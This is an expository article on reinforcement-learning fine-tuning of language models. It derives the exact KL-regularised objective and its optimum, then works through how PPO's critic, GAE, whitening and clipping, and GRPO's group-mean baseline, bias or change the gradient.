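# GRPO, PPO and other surrogates for the exact KL-regularised objective

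## The exact objective and its solution

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that developers use to fine-tune large language models. The model writes responses to prompts, some procedure scores each response with a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model should also stay close to a fixed earlier version of itself, so the exact objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from that version. A few lines of algebra give the policy that maximises this objective. PPO and GRPO follow the gradients of related functions rather than its exact gradient, because those gradients take less computation or are less noisy when estimated from samples. Working out how this substitution affects the result requires the exact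 objective first.

### The objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a response y by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it, until it draws an end marker. The probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing outputs in this way is called a policy, written π. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses this setup, with a policy that takes a prompt and produces an entire response.

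The reward r(x, y) usually comes from a learned reward model or a checker. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit a neural network whose scores predict those choices (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A checker is a short program. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses one for mathematics that extracts the final answer from a marked box in the solution and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards from a checker are called verifiable rewards.

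The fixed earlier version is the reference policy, π_ref. It is normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from it:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

E_π means an average over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. With a coefficient β > 0 to set the price of moving, the exact objective is

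J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over the prompts in the training set. Everything below holds prompt by prompt, so x drops out of the notation from here on.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores that don't reflect quality. Second, a policy trained only to maximise reward loses variety in its responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make a stronger claim about variety. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, maximising its expected value would put all probability on the single best response, because any probability placed elsewhere lowers the average. They cite this kind of degeneration in translation, summarisation,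 dialogue and code generation. The argument is a little weaker when the reward comes from a checker, since many responses tie for the best score. Any distribution over those responses has the same expected reward, so maximising it still doesn't require the policy to keep more than one of them.

The order of the arguments in the KL matters. KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over responses sampled from π, so the penalty grows when π gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. KL(π_ref‖π) is an average over responses sampled from π_ref, and the penalty grows when π gives very little probability to responses that π_ref often produces. Shah and colleagues call the first of these, the one in the exact objective, the reverse KL, which makes KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. Other papers use the names differently, so only the formula reliably shows which KL is meant. *On a few pitfalls in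 KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π), as does *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025), which calls KL(π‖π_ref) "direct".

Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between whole responses breaks up accordingly. Write h_t for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. Then

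KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ) ].

Each inner term compares two distributions over the next token and can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary. The outer average is impractical to compute exactly because it covers every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and the set is infinite if nothing caps the length, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Practical methods therefore estimate the average from samples.

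### The optimum

To find the best policy, put the reward and the penalty under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantity in the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z, so that Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

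This is a proper probability distribution. Putting it into the expression for J leaves a constant behind:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Rafailov and colleagues derive the result in an appendix, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states it in this form. Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality), so the objective has a unique maximum at π = π*, where its value is β log Z.

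The divergence inside J measures how far the policy is from where training started, while the one in the last formula measures how far it is from the optimum. Maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising the second divergence. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which writes β for what is 1/β here, concludes that reward minus penalty is a sensible metric for comparing algorithms, because it ranks policies by how close they are to the optimum.

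Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This reading makes it easy to see that if two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under π_ref.

Two further properties come up repeatedly in the analysis of surrogates. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels against Z; Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Multiplying every reward by k does change the optimum, and in exactly the way that dividing β by k would. Also, rearranging the formula for π* gives

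r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β log Z for every y,

so at the optimum the reward net of the penalty is the same for all responses, good and bad.

Knowing the formula for π* does not give us a trained policy. Z is a sum over all responses. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that one can estimate it by sampling from π_ref and averaging exp(r/β). But this gives only the value of Z, while training has to produce a network that generates responses with the right frequencies. Korbak and colleagues also note that the network may be unable to represent π* exactly.

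### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has two answers, a, which is correct and has reward 1, and b, which is wrong and has reward 0. The reference policy gives a with probability 0.2. The same example covers any question whose checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another. We can therefore let a stand for all the correct responses and b for all the wrong ones.

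Under the reference policy, the odds of a against b are 1 to 4. The optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.718, the odds become 0.68 to 1, and π*(a) = 0.405. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and π*(a) = 0.9998.

| β | π*(a) | KL(π*‖π_ref), reverse | KL(π_ref‖π*), forward | J at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 | 0.095 | 0.295 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.607 | 6.391 | 0.839 |
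| 0.04 | 1 − 6×10⁻¹¹ | 1.609 | 18.391 | 0.936 |

At β = 1 the penalty is large enough that a policy that always gave the right answer would score 1 − log 5 = −0.609, well below the reference policy's 0.2. At β = 0.1 the same policy scores within 0.00002 of the maximum, so the objective is nearly flat between "almost always right" and "always right". The reverse KL can never exceed log 5 = 1.609 here, however small β becomes, while the forward KL grows without limit as the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero. It would hardly matter which of the two an algorithm used to measure the distance to the optimum at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 they differ by a factor of four.

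The last row uses the default β that Vojnovic and Yun reported in 2025 for GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. With a 0/1 reward, this β raises the odds by a factor of exp(25), or about 70 billion. If the reference policy answers a question correctly once in 70 billion attempts, π* answers it correctly about half the time, but no training run would ever sample that one correct response. On hard questions, then, a sample-based algorithm could not get close to the exact optimum at common settings of β, because sampling limits training, rather than the penalty.

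### The exact gradient

Training moves the network's parameters in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Write J as a sum over responses of π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. The parameters affect both the weight π(y) and the logarithm inside the brackets, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] − β Σ_y π(y) · ∇log π(y)

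Since π(y)·∇log π(y) is just ∇π(y), the second sum is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so that sum is zero. Using the same identity in the first sum turns it into an average over samples:

∇J = E_π[ ( r − β log(π/π_ref) ) · ∇log π ]

A computer can estimate this by sampling a response, taking its reward, subtracting β times the log-ratio, and multiplying the result by ∇log π, the direction in parameter space that makes that response more probable. Without the penalty, this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the usual assessment that REINFORCE's estimates are right on average but so noisy that learning can be slow.

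The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number c, from the reward before multiplying:

∇J = E_π[ ( r − β log(π/π_ref) − c ) · ∇log π ]

The difference r − c is the advantage. Subtracting c does not change the average because E_π[c · ∇log π] equals c times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero. The second sum above vanished for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the proof for a baseline that varies with the situation. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) traces the idea of a baseline to experiments that Richard Sutton ran in 1984. Only c · ∇log π has to average zero, and it does for any c that does not depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies. The baseline may depend on the prompt, or on other responses to the same prompt. It need not itself average zero, although a footnote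 by Shah and colleagues suggests that it should.

If c depends on the sampled response, the argument fails because c can no longer be factored out of the sum. In the extreme case where the baseline equals the response's own reward, the advantage is always zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward.

For a response of many tokens, ∇log π(y) is a sum of one term per token, and the formula multiplies each term by the reward and log-ratio of the whole response. Tang and Munos show that each token's term can omit the log-ratios of earlier tokens, because their contribution averages to zero. The log-ratios of later tokens must stay, because each token affects the tokens after it and therefore their penalty.

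### Bias, variance and importance ratios

In the two-answer question one parameter is enough, the log-odds of answer a. Write p for π(a). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for answer a and −p for answer b, and the exact gradient works out to

∇J = p(1 − p) · [ 1 − β( log-odds of p − log-odds of 0.2 ) ].

The gradient is zero where the log-odds have risen by 1/β, which is again π*. At the start of training, p = 0.2 and the log-ratio is zero, so the gradient is 0.16 for any β.

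A single sample gives an estimate of that 0.16. The variance of the estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean, and it depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline c | Estimate if the sample is a | Estimate if the sample is b | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.230 |

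All four give the correct gradient on average. Without a baseline, the standard deviation is 0.32, twice the gradient. Using the expected reward, 0.2, as the baseline nearly halves the variance. A baseline of 0.8 is better here because it happens to give the same estimate from either answer, which removes the variance entirely. With a baseline of 2, every sample of the right answer makes that answer less probable, and the average is correct only because samples of the wrong answer have the opposite effect and are more frequent.

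Averaging over n independent samples divides the variance by n, but noise still affects the result when n is small. Tang and Munos set up a problem with 100 possible answers and random rewards, and updated the policy using an unbiased estimate of the exact gradient and a fixed step size. The policy approached π* and then hovered at a distance from it that shrank as the number of samples per update grew.

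Gradient bias is the gap between the average of the gradient estimate and the true gradient of the objective, and taking more samples does not reduce it. It typically appears when an algorithm optimises a surrogate objective, a function used in place of J because it can be computed from samples. The crudest surrogate leaves out the penalty and maximises expected reward. In the two-answer question, its gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 0.2, where training begins, this gradient and the exact one both equal 0.16, so the surrogate has no bias. At p = 0.405 and β = 1, J is at its maximum and the exact gradient is zero, but the surrogate's gradient is 0.241, so training on the surrogate continues towards p = 1. A surrogate can thus have the same gradient as the exact objective at the reference policy and still lead to a different final policy, which makes short experiments that stay close to π_ref a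 poor way to detect the bias.

So far every sample has come from the current policy (on-policy training). Generating text takes a lot of compute, so algorithms often take several update steps on one batch of responses. After the first step, π is trained on responses sampled from an older policy, π_old (off-policy training). Suppose π_old(a) = 0.2 for the right answer, a, and an update has since raised π(a) to 0.25. The true gradient of the expected reward is now 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Averaging over the old samples as if they were fresh gives 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which is too small because the right answer appears less often in the old batch than it would in a new one. Weighting each sample by its importance ratio, π(y)/π_old(y), corrects this. For answer a the ratio is 1.25, and 0.2 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

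The ratio removes this bias but can add a lot of variance. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a 1,000-token response in which each token is 1% more probable under π than under π_old has a weight of about 21,000.

### Where practical algorithms depart

Practical algorithms can change any part of the exact gradient. PPO trains a second network to supply the baseline, whereas GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward, including the reward of the response being scored. GRPO then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because multiplying the rewards by k is equivalent to dividing β by k, this gives each prompt its own effective β. An algorithm can include the KL penalty in the reward as a log-ratio, as the exact formula does, or differentiate an estimate of the KL as a separate loss term,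 which may give the gradient of a different divergence. Both PPO and GRPO also reuse samples from earlier versions of the policy and clip the importance ratios that would correct for the mismatch. Clipping reduces variance but introduces bias.

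## PPO with the KL penalty inside the reward

PPO became the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models through three OpenAI papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the method to train InstructGPT. All three papers subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as the exact gradient does. With suitable settings, this form of PPO follows the exact gradient, but the usual settings depart from it in several ways, some of which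 change the final policy.

### The recipe

PPO treats each token as a separate decision with its own reward. The reward for token t is

r_t = −β log( π_old(y_t|h_t) / π_ref(y_t|h_t) ),

where π_old is the sampling policy, the version of the model that wrote the response. The last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response. The rewards add up to r − β log(π_old(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the quantity in brackets in the exact gradient. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work with open code. They plot one summary in which the last token has a score of 4.50 and every other reward is a KL penalty.

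PPO's baseline comes from the critic, or value network, which uses the text so far to predict V(h_t), the total reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues made the critic the same size as the policy and initialised it from the reward model. They kept its parameters separate from the policy's because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

For each token, PPO multiplies the estimated advantage A_t by the importance ratio π(y_t|h_t)/π_old(y_t|h_t) and adjusts the policy to increase the product. Once the ratio moves more than a set amount, usually 0.2, away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes that token from the gradient.

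The recipe therefore keeps the policy close to two models. The KL penalty keeps it close to the fixed model π_ref, and this closeness is part of the goal. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The clip keeps the policy close to π_old, a new copy of the policy made for each batch. It limits how far the policy can move in one batch, but the policy can still move far over many batches. In the two-answer question, raising π(a) by 20% on every batch would take it from 0.2 to 0.41 in four batches and to 0.86 in eight. At β = 1 the optimum is 0.405, and only the KL penalty would stop the policy there.

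### When PPO gives the exact gradient

Suppose the algorithm makes a single update on each batch. The current policy is then the sampling policy, every ratio is 1, and the clip has no effect. Suppose also that the advantage uses the full, undiscounted reward from token t onwards:

A_t = r(x, y) − β Σ_{s≥t} log( π(y_s|h_s) / π_ref(y_s|h_s) ) − V(h_t)

The sum of A_t ∇log π(y_t|h_t) over the tokens of a response averages to exactly ∇J. A_t leaves out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, but their products with ∇log π(y_t|h_t) average to zero. The critic's prediction depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so it is a valid baseline however inaccurate it is. PPO treats the log-ratio as a constant, as the exact gradient does.

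A bad critic therefore adds variance here but no bias. That changes once the algorithm uses the critic's predictions in place of rewards.

### Generalised advantage estimation

The full reward is noisy, since it depends on every token that comes after the one in question. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) reduces the noise by relying partly on the critic. It starts from the prediction error at each token,

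δ_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t),

with V set to zero after the last token, and combines the errors with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full reward minus V(h_t), as in the exact gradient. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the token's own reward and the change in the critic's prediction after that token. Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. both used λ = 0.95 and set the general formula's discount factor γ to 1.

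A three-token example shows what λ does. The first token begins a good or a bad line of argument with equal probability. The bad one always ends in a wrong answer. After the good one, the second token is right half the time, and a wrong second token also leads to a wrong answer. If the second token is right, the third completes the correct answer 80% of the time. The chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the two-answer question. At the start of training all the log-ratios are zero, so only the final reward matters.

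The expected reward is 0.2 before the first token and 0.4 after a good one, so the true advantage of a good first token is 0.2. GAE estimates it as

A_1 = −V(h_1) + (1 − λ) V(h_2) + λ(1 − λ) V(h_3) + λ² r.

The table compares an exact critic with one that predicts 0.2 whatever the tokens are.

| λ | Exact critic: mean | Exact critic: variance | Constant critic: mean | Constant critic: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
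| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0.240 |

Lowering λ reduces variance without adding bias if the critic is exact, but with the constant critic it also weakens the signal, until at λ = 0 the policy learns nothing about its first token. A critic that is wrong in a particular direction can even give the estimated advantage the wrong sign. Suppose it predicts 0.2 at the start, and then 0.5 after a bad first token until the answer arrives. The true advantage of that token is −0.2, but the estimate is +0.3 at λ = 0 and stays positive until λ reaches about 0.77, so training with a smaller λ makes the bad token more probable.

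The problem grows with response length. If the critic's prediction changes in response to a token only k tokens later, GAE multiplies the credit for that token by λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, a delay of 14 tokens halves the credit. In a 48-token summary, the final reward contributes directly to the first token's credit with a weight of 9%. In a 1,000-token solution, that weight is around 10⁻²², so the first token's credit depends almost entirely on the critic.

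This can also change the balance between reward and penalty, because GAE shrinks the final reward but not the token's own log-ratio. Suppose that in the earlier two-answer question, the first of 100 tokens determines the answer, the rest follow automatically, and the critic's prediction is constant. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.0062 at the first token, while that token's penalty has a weight of 1. The policy therefore behaves as if β were 160 times larger, and with β = 0.1 it converges to π(a) = 0.21 instead of the exact optimum of 0.9998. A trained critic should do much better, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on the critic when λ is below 1.

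### Whitening and changes to the reward

PPO implementations usually whiten the advantages by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The mean acts as an additional baseline. It includes the sample being scored, but this hardly matters in a batch of hundreds of responses. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole gradient. Because the KL penalty is already inside the reward, it is scaled by the same factor as the rest of the reward, so the optimum doesn't change.

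Whitening affects training near the optimum π*. There, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response, so with an accurate critic the advantages shrink towards zero. Dividing them by their standard deviation scales them up again, which mostly amplifies the critic's errors. With a fixed learning rate, the steps then don't get smaller as the policy approaches π*.

In the optional reward whitening that Huang and colleagues describe, the code subtracts the mean m of the per-token rewards, divides by their standard deviation s, and adds m back. The result is r_t/s + m(1 − 1/s), so every token gains the same constant, which makes a response's total reward depend on its length. For 50 tokens with a score of 4.5 on the last and zero on the rest, m = 0.09, s = 0.63 and the constant is −0.053, which slightly penalises each token. Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening made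 summaries shorter and that their judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well. A negative constant could explain these results, although its sign depends on the batch.

Clipping the reward changes the objective, so PPO no longer optimises J even if it follows the gradient correctly. If a score of 5 is capped at 2, the optimal policy no longer prefers that response to one that scores 2, and keeps the two in the proportions they had under π_ref. A cap of 1 has no effect on a 0/1 reward. Huang and colleagues' code also changes the objective by giving a score of −1 to any summary that lacks an end marker. This is meant as a penalty, but their reward model gives some finished summaries less than −1, so an unfinished summary can score higher than a finished one. InstructGPT's objective adds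 a term to J that rewards high probability on pretraining text, which OpenAI included to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks.

### A moving β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from π_ref, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

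e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2
new β = β · (1 + 0.1 e)

β rises when the policy is too far from π_ref and falls when it is too close. Each batch changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches.

While β is changing, π* changes too, so the algorithm is not maximising any single J. If the KL settles at the target, β stops changing, and the exact gradient then leads to the optimum for that final β. That optimum also has the highest expected reward of any policy at the target KL. In the two-answer question, a target of 0.109 leads to β = 1 and π(a) = 0.405.

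The policy cannot reach some KL targets. The KL in that question cannot exceed 1.609, so with a target of 2 the controller would keep lowering β towards zero and the penalty would disappear. Real training averages the KL over many prompts, but the same thing can happen if the target is higher than the KL the policy would reach by pursuing reward alone.

Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.05 for their main runs. Their records show that the final KL depends strongly on β. Three policies with the same starting point and reward model ended at a KL of 3.8 with β = 0.10, 9.4 with β = 0.07 and 19.0 with β = 0.05. The KL also depends on the random seed. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached a KL of around 50 and 85. These two runs scored higher than the others on reward minus penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than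 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words. PPO had optimised its objective well in these runs, and the failure came from the reward model.

### Several updates per batch

Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. all made four passes over each batch, during which π moves away from π_old. The importance ratios correct for part of this mismatch, but the penalty inside the reward is still computed with π_old, so it doesn't grow as π changes.

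In the earlier two-answer example, now with β = 1, the update moves π(a) from 0.2 to 0.25. The exact gradient at 0.25 is 0.134, because the penalty now opposes the increase. PPO still follows the penalty-free gradient of 0.1875, which is 40% too large, because the log-ratio in its reward is still zero. Without the clip, enough passes over this batch would take the policy all the way to always answering a. Within a batch, the clip therefore has to limit how far the policy moves, as the penalty does across batches.

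The error does not change the final policy in this example. If π_old is already π*, the reward minus the penalty is the same for both answers, so further passes favour neither. Reusing a batch can make the policy overshoot on the way to π*, but the next batch uses an updated penalty. Longer responses add another bias, because each token's ratio omits changes in the probabilities of earlier tokens.

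### Removing the critic and the clip

Many of PPO's components exist to control variance. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that language models don't need most of them, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had over 90%. They expected the gradient to be less noisy than in the robotics and game problems PPO was developed for, so accepting bias to reduce variance would be a mistake.

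They tested this first by training Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ. Turning off the clip then helped slightly, if anything. The clip had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, but they made only two updates per batch. More updates would move the ratios further from 1 and make the clip matter more.

Their main comparison covered summaries and dialogue. "Vanilla policy gradient" keeps the critic as a baseline but sets λ = 1 and drops the ratio and the clip. REINFORCE also drops the critic and uses a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples k responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the other k − 1. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with reference responses from the datasets, and the table gives the percentage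 of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | HH dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | HH dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient while keeping the critic gains 2.8 to 20.3 points. Removing the critic then adds at most 3 points. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against how PPO used its critic than against having one. RLOO improves further, but it requires more sampling because it uses several responses per prompt.

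Differences in tuning and reply length may have widened the gaps. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO. Their PPO model on Llama also wrote very short replies, averaging 16.5 tokens against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with k = 4, and the judge had to choose the more helpful reply. PPO might have lost by less if its replies had not become so short.

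### The case for a better critic

The responses in those experiments were short. In long mathematical solutions, a single wrong step can ruin the answer, so it is more useful to know which tokens were responsible. *VinePPO* (2024) examined PPO's critic on reasoning problems and found that it barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps. The paper's method keeps token-level credit but replaces the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo estimates, which average the rewards of continuations sampled from an intermediate point. It beat both PPO and methods without a critic on several mathematical tasks. The estimates are unbiased, but they require extra sampling.

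Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the critic and tried to train it properly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and averaged its scores over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Ordinary PPO scored 5%. DAPO, a relative of GRPO with no critic, had scored 50%, and VAPO reached 60%.

They trace PPO's failure to two of the standard settings. One is λ = 0.95, for the reasons above. The other is starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished text. Huang and colleagues had seen the same property in their own reward models, whose scores were almost always negative before the end marker. In one summary, the score began at −4.87 and finished at 0.65.

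A critic like this can teach the policy to stop early. Suppose it predicts −5 at every point before the end, and the true reward is 0 whenever the response ends. With λ = 0.95, ending now has an estimated advantage of 5, while continuing for another 50 tokens has an estimated advantage of 5 × 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.38. The policy learns to stop, although stopping earns no more reward than continuing. At λ = 1 both estimates are 5, so the policy has no reason to prefer stopping. This fits what Yue and colleagues saw in ordinary PPO, where responses shrank drastically until the model answered without any reasoning. Ahmadian and colleagues' short replies may have a similar cause, but their experiment does not isolate it.

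VAPO changes the critic and its use in three ways. Before the policy starts to learn, the critic trains on full returns from a fixed policy. Without this step, VAPO scored 11. The critic then keeps learning from full returns (λ = 1) while the policy uses a smaller λ. Without separate values of λ, VAPO scored 33. The policy's λ also depends on the response length l, with λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l). Without this dependence, VAPO scored 45.

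The last formula gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000, so GAE looks ahead over roughly 5% of the response, whatever the length. The final reward still has almost no direct weight at the first token, so VAPO depends on an accurate critic as much as ordinary PPO does. It improves on ordinary PPO by training the critic on unbiased targets.

The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for the critic than the ablations are, because VAPO also makes four other changes, including an extra loss that imitates correct solutions. Without that loss it scored 54, four points above DAPO, or about one problem out of 30. Yue and colleagues also say that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses PPO with a critic and full returns, performs on par with GRPO and DAPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists the critic's accuracy and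 the length-dependent λ among VAPO's possible weaknesses.

PPO did badly on both short dialogue and long mathematics when it relied on a critic's biased predictions. Setting λ = 1 removes that bias with or without a critic. A well-trained critic may improve results further on long solutions, where it can give different tokens different credit, but the comparison with DAPO doesn't show by how much.

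## Using the group's average reward as the baseline

GRPO replaces PPO's critic with the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the method, and DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The group mean gives the correct reward gradient up to a constant factor, and with a moderately large group it is almost as good a baseline as the prompt's true expected reward. However, a group gives no reward gradient when all its responses earn the same reward.

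### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses from π_old, scores them, and maximises the expected value of

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_it · A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_i ) − β · k3_it ],

with A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ_it is the importance ratio of its token t. The minimum and the clip come from PPO and work the same way. A_i is the advantage, which is the same for every token of the response. The last term, k3_it, estimates the KL divergence from π_ref using one token. It equals u − 1 − log u, where u is the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π.

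GRPO drops PPO's critic and, with it, generalised advantage estimation. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last one. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate loss term, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation.

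In the original experiment, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model, with 64 responses per question and β = 0.04. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so the clip had no effect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes the objective slightly differently, with one ratio for the whole response and no division by length.

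To isolate the effect of the baseline, we assume that each batch is used for one update, the advantage is just r_i minus the group mean, there is no division by length, and the gradient of the KL term is exact.

### Including the response's own reward

A baseline must not depend on the response it is applied to, and the group mean does. The effect is easy to work out. Let m_i be the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. Then

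r_i − mean(r) = (1 − 1/G) · (r_i − m_i).

The responses are independent, so with m_i as the baseline, (r_i − m_i) · ∇log π(y_i) averages to the exact gradient of the expected reward. With the full group mean as the baseline, the average is 1 − 1/G times that gradient, because the response's own reward makes up 1/G of the mean. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) both derive this factor.

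m_i itself is the leave-one-out baseline of RLOO, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) credits to Kool and colleagues (2019). In a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the group mean is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. With leave-one-out, the right answer has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Each group-mean advantage is three quarters of the corresponding leave-one-out advantage.

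In the two-answer question, where the policy starts with π(a) = 0.2 and the true gradient is 0.16, groups of four give these estimates:

| Right answers in the group | Probability | Estimate, group mean | Estimate, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.16 |

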